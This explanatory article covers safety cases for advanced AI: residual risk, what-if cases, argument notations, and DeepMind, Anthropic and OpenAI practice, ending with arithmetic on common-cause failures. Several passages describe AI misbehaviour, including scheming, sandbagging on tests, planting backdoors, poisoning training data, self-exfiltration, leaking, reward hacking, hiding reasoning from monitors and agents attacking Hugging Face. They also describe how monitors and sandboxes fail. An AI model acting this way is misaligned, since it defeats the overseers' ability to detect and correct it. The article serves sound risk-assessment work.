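# Safety cases for advanced AI: residual risk and what-if analysis

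## Safety cases and residual risk: the basic terms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft have written such arguments for decades, often to satisfy a regulator. Since 2024, researchers and governments have been working out how developers of advanced AI systems could write them. A developer would normally write one before a major decision, such as releasing a model to the public, when some of the protections that safety depends on may still be unfinished.

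Suppose that a developer plans to release a model in three months and expects a monitoring system, which reads the model's activity and blocks dangerous uses, to be ready by then. The board wants to know now how risky the release will be. The answer depends on what the developer assumes about the monitor. Suppose that the chance of a serious incident in the first year is 1% without the monitor and 0.1% with it, because a working monitor would stop nine incidents in ten. The engineers think it 80% likely that the monitor will be working on the day of release, and for simplicity it either works all year or not at all. The developer can report 0.1% if it assumes that the monitor will work, 1% if it gives the monitor no credit, or 0.28% if it weights the two possibilities by their probability (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%). All three calculations are correct, but the highest figure is ten times the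 lowest.

### Risk, and what remains of it

Much of the vocabulary comes from Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 2014), international guidance for committees that write safety provisions into technical standards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A swimming pool behind a rented holiday house is always a hazard, but the risk depends on who is staying there, and it is much higher for a family with a two-year-old than for a group of adult swimmers. A *pathway* is a sequence of events that leads from the source of danger, such as the pool or an AI system, to harm. For example, the back door is left open, the child wanders out, and nobody notices for three minutes.

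A *mitigation* is any measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. A pool fence with a self-closing gate makes a child less likely to fall in, and a parent who knows how to resuscitate a child makes a fall less likely to end in death. A fence that the owner has ordered but the builder has not yet installed is a *planned mitigation*, meaning one that is intended but not yet in place or shown to work. It becomes a *demonstrated mitigation* once it is installed and the owner has tested it in the garden. Testing it there matters because a manufacturer's trial of the same gate on level concrete proves little about how it will work on a slope.

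*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigations, including the chance that they fail. That chance is easy to forget. For example, people thinking about a fenced pool may not consider that a guest could prop the gate open. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's protective measures from the risk that remains after the user has put all protective measures in place. The fence builder and the family could therefore quote different figures for the same pool, as could an AI developer and a hospital that adds its own checks to the developer's model. Readers need to know which measures a figure accounts for before comparing it with another.

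Mitigations can also fail together. If the gate alarm and the motion sensor in the pool share a fuse, both stop working when it blows. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Multiplying the two probabilities of failure as if they were independent underestimates the chance that both mitigations fail.

A system can be safe and still carry some risk. Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", as quoted in *Risk and Safety*, an introduction to the subject by the sensor maker Keyence. The phrase "safe enough" in the definition of a safety case also allows for some risk. Before an argument can show that a system meets the standard, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and perhaps whether the developer must reduce it further where that is reasonably practicable.

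### Base case and what-if case

The *base case* is the assessment on which the decision rests, made under the conditions the developer expects. The owner of the pool expects the fence to be up before the first guests arrive in June, so the base case for the June letting assumes a fence. A *what-if case* is a separate assessment that assumes a stated mitigation is missing, weaker or defeated, and works out the resulting risk. In one what-if case, the builder is late and the family arrives to an unfenced pool. In another, the fence is up but the latch sticks in hot weather. Each of these assessments yields a *conditional risk*, which is the risk if a stated assumption holds, rather than the risk across all possibilities.

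In the invented monitor example, 0.1% is the conditional risk given a working monitor. A developer who confidently expects the monitor to be ready may well use that figure in its base case. In the what-if case where the monitor is not ready, the risk is 1%. Only the 0.28% figure is a residual risk in the full sense, because it includes the chance that the monitor is not ready.

Reporting only the blended figure of 0.28% would hide the fact that about 70% of the risk comes from the one-in-five chance of having no monitor, which the board could address by delaying the release. Separate figures make this visible. But a developer that puts 0.1% in the summary and 1% in an appendix understates the risk almost threefold to everyone who reads only the summary. The definition doesn't require an optimistic base case, so a developer that expects a one-in-five chance of the monitor being delayed can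 include that chance in the base case. Separate what-if cases can make an assessment more honest, or they can give a developer a respectable way to advertise a figure that holds only if everything works, depending on how the developer builds the base case and what it reports beside it.

### The four parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They illustrate the division by sketching a case for a large language model that anyone with a free account can use, but they do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

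The objectives are the conditions a system must meet to count as safe enough. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Objectives must concern outcomes rather than process, because a developer could test a model with the best available methods and still release something dangerous.

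The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that, if true, together imply that the developer has met the objectives. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to state its confidence in each claim. They put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader presumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In their sketch, they argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried. They break this claim down by setting red lines, which are capabilities the model must not have, and claiming that the model falls short of each one.

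Evidence supports the claims. The sketch lists a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of consulting experts on where to set the red lines, test results and the scripts that produced them, reports from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to try to make the system misbehave), and a forecast of how much later improvements could increase the model's abilities. Evidence includes an account of how it was produced, so that a reviewer can judge how much weight to give it.

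The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument is valid. It describes the system, its safeguards and who has access to it, and lists the assumptions. The sketch assumes, for example, a margin for one year of expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress uses up this margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

For the pool, the objective might be that no small child can reach the water alone. The argument is that the only way in is through a self-closing gate. The evidence is the builder's certificate and the owner's fifty trials of the latch. The scope is this summer and this fence, provided that guests don't move the garden furniture.

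Buhl and colleagues include "assumptions about the effectiveness of safeguards" in a safety case's scope. The developer can therefore state there that the unfinished monitor is running. The rest of the argument may be sound, but it covers only a world in which the monitor runs. If the monitor is late, the board learns only that the safety case no longer applies, and it has no figure for the risk it actually faces. A what-if case estimates in advance what the risk would be without the monitor.

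Three more terms describe what can go wrong with the argument. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. A heavy bench beside the pool fence is a defeater for the claim that the gate is the only way in, because a child could climb the bench. The owner can remove the defeater by moving the bench. If the owner knowingly accepts the doubt and leaves the bench there, the defeater becomes a *residual doubt*. A *counter-case* is a structured argument, usually by a reviewer, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. An inspector who found the bench, the slope and the shared fuse could use them to build one.

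### From nuclear plants to AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, industries such as energy and transport had until then mostly assured safety by following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. The Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use and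 setting, and much of the writing on AI has borrowed that definition.

Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they work, though practitioners mostly believe that they do. Critics have long complained that a poor case creates a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

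*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is one of three bodies of work from 2024 that are the usual starting points for AI. It defines a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting, meaning that the estimated probability over a set period of use is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. It describes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it would not do so even if it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these kinds in roughly that order as systems grow more powerful.

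Because of that order, safety cases for more capable models depend more on planned mitigations, which someone has to finish and then maintain. An argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm still holds without a monitor, but a control argument that relies on the monitor fails without it.

Buhl and colleagues published their account of the four parts later in 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also made safety cases a research programme. AISI held that nobody could yet build a full case for models far more advanced than those of the time. It set out instead to produce "sketches", which detail the arguments and evidence that a particular safety method would need. AISI warned that even a sketch has to make assumptions about future experiments or about methods that do not exist yet, so safety cases for AI have relied from the beginning on protections that had not been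 built.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, object that this literature concentrates on the moment of deployment. Engineers in aviation or defence maintain a safety case from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. In the invented example, this practice would let the developer change the monitor's status from planned to demonstrated as test results came in, and update the figures to match. If the developer wrote the safety case only once, just before release, it would have to guess about the monitor.

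### Practice in late 2026

Few safety cases for frontier models have been published so far. Much of the public material consists of sketches, templates, or related documents. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it will publish the findings of its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave, in system cards or "Risk Reports".

OpenAI has lately said the most about safety cases by name. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star we are building towards" and concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will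 be hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* pointed out that the accompanying guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice but doubted that following all of them would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

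By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it already had. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the new processes the company has introduced, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an OpenAI statement that the work of four outside assessors is "complementing our safety cases". An outsider cannot tell from the label alone how far those documents meet the September ambition.

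The November post also contains a real example of a mitigation that failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now writes that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. A risk assessment written in June that assumed the sandbox would hold would have been out of date within weeks.

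OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed a wider rule, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. They want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company's own systems with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. A monitor that is not yet in place should therefore not count at release. It is harder to decide whether a planned monitor should count in an assessment written months earlier, when the developer is already committing money and a launch date to the model.

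## Building the base case

A board deciding how to treat a planned monitor needs an argument that shows where the monitor fits and what depends on it. A developer builds this argument in six steps: specify the decision the case supports, describe the system and its setting, list the pathways to harm, state a claim about each pathway, attach evidence to the claims, and record whether each mitigation is demonstrated, planned or only assumed. In practice, teams go back and forth between these steps because gathering evidence tends to reveal pathways that nobody had listed.

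### From the decision to the record of mitigations

The decision comes first because it determines how much the argument has to prove. In the invented monitor example, a board deciding today whether to pay for a launch can still change its mind in three months, so it may reasonably count on a monitor that it would have to leave out if it were deciding on release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) advises reviewers to ask which decision a case supports, and it holds a case for releasing a model to a stricter standard than a research exercise. Anthropic (2025) answers this question on the first page of a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. The model had not reached the capability threshold that would require such a report, so no decision under the company's safety policy depended on the report.

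A safety case needs to specify more than the model's name, because the same model can answer questions in a chat window or work for hours with access to a company's code, where it could do far more damage. Barrett and colleagues want a case to specify whether it covers the model alone or also the tools, long-term memory and guardrails around it, who uses it, and what oversight applies. They point out that "internal deployment" at Google could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. They also want the case to include a period of validity and a description of the behaviour that would end it early, since a case may rely on the model lacking some abilities that developers are always trying to improve.

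After describing the system, the developer can ask how it could do harm. In the invented example, a customer might use the model to break into somebody else's network, or the model might delete a customer's data while working on an innocent task. The developer then writes a claim for each of these pathways to harm, worded so that evidence could show it to be false. Engineers can test the claim that "the monitor blocks at least nine in ten attempts to break into a network", for example, but "the monitor is effective" is too vague to test. The test results become the evidence, together with a note of which version of the model and the monitor the engineers tested.

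The last step is to list every mitigation the claims rely on and mark each as demonstrated, planned or assumed. Suppose the developer in the example has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and tested the refusals on the version it will release. That mitigation is demonstrated, while the monitor is planned. The developer may also be counting on customers to notice and report strange behaviour, although it has never checked whether they do and has no plan to check. That mitigation is assumed, and it deserves more suspicion than the monitor because nobody is responsible for making it work. The list should also show which mitigations the 1% and 0.1% figures already include.

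### Two notations for one argument

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram so that readers can trace each claim to its evidence. The two best-known notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), developed by the London safety consultancy Adelard. The fenced swimming pool example is small enough to illustrate both.

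In GSN, a claim is called a goal. The owner writes the main goal, that no small child can reach the water alone, in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is to deal with every way in. Below the strategy are two more goals, that the fence has no gap a child could squeeze through and that the gate always latches itself. A circle under each goal refers to the evidence for it, which GSN calls a solution. The evidence is the builder's certificate for the fence and the owner's fifty trials for the latch. Boxes at the side record the context (this summer, this fence) and the assumptions (guests leave the garden furniture where it is). A small diamond under a goal means the author has yet to support it.

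CAE has the same shape but only three main elements. Claims replace goals, evidence replaces solutions, and an argument sits between a claim and whatever supports it. The argument must explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one, an explanation CAE's users call a side-warrant. In the pool example, the side-warrant is that a child could get in only through a gap or through the gate. A child could also climb over from the heavy bench beside the fence, which defeats the side-warrant even though both lower claims are still true. An inspector who checked only the evidence for each lower claim would miss this problem.

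Writers of AI safety cases have sometimes left out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues object to a published CAE diagram in which evidence hangs directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Test results show only how the system did on the tests, so the writers still have to argue that a system which fails them would also fail at a real attack.

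Neither notation, in its basic form, shows whether a mitigation exists. A circle labelled "monitor test results" looks the same whether the engineers have run the test or only plan to. A developer has to add that information, for instance by writing "planned" on every item that depends on unfinished work.

### DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, deals with scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. As Barrett and colleagues set it out, the argument has two premises:

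1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is operating in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The argument's first premise is that a model can cause severe harm through scheming only if it has both stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind supports this with published research and its own analysis of threats. The second premise is that the model lacks at least one of the two, and for this DeepMind relies on tests in which the model attempts stand-in tasks. If both premises hold, the model will not cause severe harm through scheming.

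This design is attractive because DeepMind does not have to prove anything about the model's goals. The argument also holds if one of the two sets of tests turns out to be wrong. This helps less than it may seem to, because the two abilities probably improve together as models become more capable in general, so a model that has one is more likely to have the other. A model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, could also make both sets of results misleading at once, which would be a common-cause failure in the evidence.

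The case depends mostly on the first premise, because that premise replaces a list of pathways. It rules out every pathway at once, but only if severe harm always requires stealth. If a model could cause a disaster with one bad change that passed ordinary checks, its score on a stealth test would be irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues raise this objection in their external review of the case.

The premise also depends on human oversight, a mitigation that is easy to overlook because an inability argument can appear not to need any. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same exceptional skill. This works only if people oversee the model's work about as closely as they oversee each other's, because a model with less oversight could do harm with less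 stealth. Barrett and colleagues found no detailed account of the model's oversight in the paper, so a record of mitigations would have to list it as assumed.

### Why Anthropic argued nine pathways one by one

Anthropic's pilot report covers sabotage, which the company defines as misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk about the work, describes how the team first planned to make three largely independent arguments but later gave up that plan. The arguments were from capability (the model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage), alignment (it did not intend to) and control (staff would catch an attempt in time). If the plan had worked, it would have been powerful, because a catastrophe would have required all three arguments to be wrong. If the arguments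 were truly independent, the small probabilities of each being wrong would multiply into a tiny one.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. Bowman thinks current models can already do "quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them, so the capability argument fails for simple kinds of sabotage. He finds the alignment argument nearly convincing and does not believe the models have hidden malign intentions. But the team could not rule out that some unusual context would make a model depart from its normal persona in a single conversation, at a moment when it could do damage. On control, he says no leading developer, including Anthropic, has all the monitoring infrastructure a compelling argument would need, partly because of difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time.

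These weaknesses matter more for some kinds of sabotage than for others, because a single lapse is enough to leak a document but not to corrupt a whole research programme. The team therefore listed nine pathways and assessed how often the model would have to misbehave in each one and how difficult its hardest single action would be. It then graded the factors that made each pathway unlikely as weak, moderate or strong. The table shows the grades for the model's lack of harmful goals and for monitoring, along with any other factor that Anthropic considered at least moderate.

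| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Lack of harmful goals | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak | Limited reliance on AI for this research |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
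| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate on both | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Leaking the company's information | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Copying itself out and operating on its own | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong | Limited stakes, security of the model's files, limited ability |
| Running inside the company without authorisation | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak | Limited ability |
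| Sabotaging research at other large AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited scale and access |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate | Limited scale and access |

The first row shows how the grades combine. Monitoring gets a low grade because a model could do slightly careless work without writing down that it meant to, leaving monitors no evidence to find. But the model would have to do this constantly, which would require a stable harmful goal, and Anthropic had found little sign of one. People also still took part in every critical piece of the research, though Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work. It estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard.

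Anthropic felt least able to rule out leaking, though this pathway is also the furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Leaking takes only one simple action, so the model's unreliability on long tasks and its lack of a lasting goal provide little reassurance. In a small test, Anthropic let the model discover apparent wrongdoing at a fictional AI company in 11 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. The model never leaked anything. If the 110 runs were independent, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the actual upper bound is higher.

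The report gives no overall probability because the team did not think it understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. A board could not compare this assessment with a numerical limit on risk, but it could see which pathways depended on which protections.

Some protections apply to many pathways. Anthropic trusts its fairly simple monitoring largely because it believes that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it trusts the alignment tests partly for the same reason. If that belief were wrong, both columns of grades would be too favorable. Switching to pathways therefore didn't make the protections independent, though it did make the assumptions they share easier to find.

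One of those supports was file permissions, which determine which people and programs can read or change a file. Bowman says that most of the last several months of work went into gathering information by talking to hundreds of people. The team would imagine the model doing something strange and ask who would see it, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would receive an urgent alert. The team learned that the argument for two or three of the pathways depended on a file-permissions issue that "no one had been tracking". Under the original plan, permissions would probably have been one detail among many within the control argument. Their importance became obvious when the team worked through each pathway separately and kept finding the same issue. In the terms of a mitigation record, Anthropic had been assuming that the permissions were sound.

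Anthropic was also careful about dates in the report. It finished the report on 26 October 2025 but based it largely on the situation up to 20 August, and used later edits to clarify that situation rather than to add new safeguards. It put possible new mitigations in an appendix. The one exception is the argument about poisoned training data, where Anthropic counts the stronger audits and monitoring it expects to have in future. This is defensible, since a poisoned model would have to get past those later checks before it could do harm, and Anthropic gives the factor its lowest grade. Because the report lists this factor separately instead of folding it into a single figure, a sceptical reader can find it and discount it.

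METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and saw an unredacted version, agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has kept the design since then. According to METR (2026), the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 again grades the mitigating factors on each pathway and adds four general claims that apply to all pathways. A broader Anthropic risk report that covers the same model lists eight sabotage pathways.

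### What OpenAI asks for during training

DeepMind and Anthropic wrote about models they had already trained. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover a model still in training, and set out what a developer should have in place before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI divides the guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

The first technical safeguards concern what the model learns. According to The Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding *reward hacks*, in which a model cheats at a task to earn its reward, and should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. They should track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and stop at set thresholds. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to leave incriminating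 thoughts out of it, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful.

Other measures are there in case this training fails. Developers should use unfinished versions of the model from the same run to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. They should also test every service the model could access, such as a stored copy of web pages. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what the model did.

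IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with a veto. The reviewers might include a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the training run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider both in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause. Developers should also be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects.

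These news reports describe the guidelines as mainly a list of mitigations. A training team could turn the list into a base case by stating which pathway each mitigation blocks and what evidence shows that it does. The team could mark an automatic pause as planned until it succeeds in a drill, and as demonstrated after that.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a wider arrangement with four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A model goes through three stages and has to pass a safety review before advancing to the next one. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model inside sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company use it.

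OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage. During research it is least sure of the model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, gives frontier models no live internet access during training, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. As a model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. A mitigation can change status as the model advances, so the base case for each stage needs its own record. For example, a sandbox may be a demonstrated mitigation in the research stage, but little of that evidence applies to an employee's computer, where the model has much more freedom.

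The four layers can also fail together. OpenAI notes that monitoring works better on a model that writes out an intention to cheat than on one that leaves it out. A model that hid its intentions would make monitoring less reliable and its alignment tests harder to trust. OpenAI evaluates how easily monitors can read its models, during training and again before deployment, so it has some chance of noticing a model that hides its intentions.

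OpenAI has built one part of the arrangement into its computing infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which can halt research jobs that use a model. Each job that lets a model act as an agent must link to an approved safety case. Whenever the job requests output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After a decision to stop a job, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request. Because a team needs an approved safety case to do this research, it can't leave writing one until the week before release.

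### Does the case start too late?

Feakins and colleagues object to the literature's focus on deployment. They argue that in a typical AI safety case, developers call a model safe because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are one step among many. For AI, the equivalent decisions might include changing the training data so that a model learns less about chemical or biological weapons, or asking, before building a new design, whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

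In its pilot report, Anthropic admits that its training of Opus 4 put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, which probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Several of the report's arguments depend on monitors that read this reasoning, so a training choice had weakened a mitigation that the company relied on after deployment. By the time the team wrote its argument, it could only disclose the problem. Anthropic moved away from the practice in later models so that it could rely on their reasoning somewhat more. A safety case begun before training might have prompted that change earlier.

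There are several answers to the criticism. Buhl and colleagues intended safety cases to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and they include design, training and fine-tuning in development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues' paper briefly discusses the whole life of a system, but think that the field has done little with the idea. Practice has since moved in their direction. OpenAI's guidelines apply in the middle of training. According to METR, the first general claim in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 covers any model that the company trains under its current standard practices, so the training process is now part of the argument. Anthropic's broader risk report has a section on how the company's mitigations against the risks of automated research have changed since the previous report. Engineers in other industries expect safety cases to be kept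 up to date in this way.

A developer could also reply that late testing is unavoidable in AI because developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas aviation engineers can usually explain why a change to a fan blade makes it stronger. OpenAI doubts that AI safety cases can easily match the rigour of aviation because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This unpredictability is a fair reason to rely heavily on tests of the finished model, but not to start the safety case late, because a developer that can't predict the effects of its choices has more reason to record them.

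One part of the criticism still applies to the newer practice. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by phase, with pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions in one phase affect the others. OpenAI's three stages could run into the same problem if a different team wrote a fresh argument at each review. For example, a release case that relied on a monitor reading the model's reasoning would need to cite the training records to show that the graders never saw that reasoning.

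## Estimating the residual risk

From a list of pathways and mitigations, a board can see what could go wrong and what should prevent it, but not how likely harm still is with the mitigations in place. To estimate that, a developer takes one pathway at a time and multiplies three quantities:

*harmful events per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes harm if nothing stops it × chance that all the mitigations fail*

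If the mitigations fail independently of each other, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. The developer then adds up the results for all the pathways, but should add only harms of similar severity, because a total that mixes leaked documents with city-wide blackouts is of little use.

In the invented example, the earlier figures of 1% and 0.1% covered the whole model, and the developer did not explain where they came from. The rest of the example uses new invented numbers for a single pathway, in which a customer uses the model to break into somebody else's network. The developer expects 0.1 serious attempts a year, or one every ten years, and thinks each has a 10% chance of causing serious harm if nothing stops it. A filter reads each request and blocks dangerous ones, but it fails 10% of the time. The monitor, when running, misses 20% of attacks,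 so the calculation assumes that the engineers finish building it.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 harmful events a year

A frequency of 0.0002 a year is equivalent to one event every 5,000 years. A frequency this low is almost equal to the probability of at least one event in a year, so the developer could also report an annual risk of 0.02%. A second pathway with a risk of 0.0001 a year would bring the total to 0.0003. To estimate the risk without a particular mitigation, the developer can use the same formula with that mitigation's chance of failure set to 1.

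### When one cause defeats both mitigations

The figure of 0.0002 is correct only if a failure of the filter makes a failure of the monitor no more likely. Suppose instead that both use the same small language model to recognise attacks. An attacker who finds a wording that this model misreads gets past both at once. The developer puts the chance of such a shared failure at 5%, and in the other 95% of cases the two mitigations fail independently as before. The chance that both fail is now:

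0.05 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.069

Multiplying this by 0.01 (0.1 attempts a year times the 0.1 chance of harm) gives 0.00069 harmful events a year, or about one every 1,450 years. This is almost three and a half times the earlier figure. The shared cause accounts for 0.0005 of the 0.00069, or 72%.

The shared cause contributes most of the risk because one event, with a 5% chance, is enough to make both mitigations fail. For them to fail by coincidence, two separate failures must happen together, which has only a 10% × 20% = 2% chance. Even a shared cause with a 2% chance would add about as much risk as coincidental failures.

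This affects which improvements are worth making. If the engineers halve the filter's own failure rate, the risk falls by only 14%, to about 0.0006. If they halve the chance of the shared failure, it falls by 36%, to about 0.00045. Adding a third mitigation that fails 10% of the time would cut the risk tenfold if its failures were independent of the others. But if it relies on the same small language model, the risk falls only to 0.00052, and adding more layers like it could not bring the risk below 0.0005.

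Failures can also be correlated without a shared component. Suppose that half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who beat the filter 18% of the time and the monitor 36% of the time, while unskilled attackers beat them 2% and 4% of the time. The averages are still 10% and 20%, but both mitigations fail in 3.3% of attempts instead of 2%. The table compares this with other ways the failures could be related.

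| Relation between the failures (invented example) | Chance that both fail | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Half of the attempts come from skilled attackers | 3.3% | 0.00033 |
| 5% shared cause, already included in the 10% and 20% | 5.8% | 0.00058 |
| 5% shared cause, on top of the 10% and 20% | 6.9% | 0.00069 |
| The monitor fails whenever the filter does | 10% | 0.001 |

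A developer that tests each mitigation separately can't tell which row it is in. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the monitor misses 20%, the chance that both miss the same attack could be anything from zero to 10%. Engineers can narrow this range by running the same attacks against both. Out of 100 attacks, about two should get past both mitigations if the failures are independent, and about seven if there is a 5% shared cause. The test only works if it includes whatever triggers the shared failure. For example, a test run with the power on won't reveal that a power cut disables both mitigations.

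Some shared causes are organisational. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a developer could take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. The argument depends on staff detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and switching the system off within one more. The same team and budget may support all three steps, so a round of redundancies could slow them all down.

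### Where the inputs come from

Engineers have two standard ways of mapping how an accident happens. An *event tree* starts with an initiating event and branches forward. In the invented example, it starts with a serious attempt and branches according to whether the filter stops it, whether the monitor stops it, and whether it causes serious harm. Multiplying the probabilities along the worst branch gives the formula above. A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In the example, it would show that the filter and the monitor depend on the same language model, so an analyst drawing it would have a good chance of noticing the common cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that nuclear risk analysts combine the two methods.

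A *Bayesian network* can represent more complicated relationships. It is a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities, and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities whose arrows point to it. For the skilled attackers, an analyst would draw arrows from "attacker's skill" to both "filter fails" and "monitor fails". The calculation then accounts for the likelihood that an attacker who beats one mitigation is skilled enough to beat the other.

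The developer still has to put numbers on the diagram. Engineers can measure how often the filter fails by attacking it, but showing that the failure rate is very low takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 independent attacks with no failures. The engineers would also have to argue that their attacks resemble those real attackers will use next year. No laboratory test can measure how many people will make a serious attempt, so the developer has to estimate this from past incidents and expert judgement.

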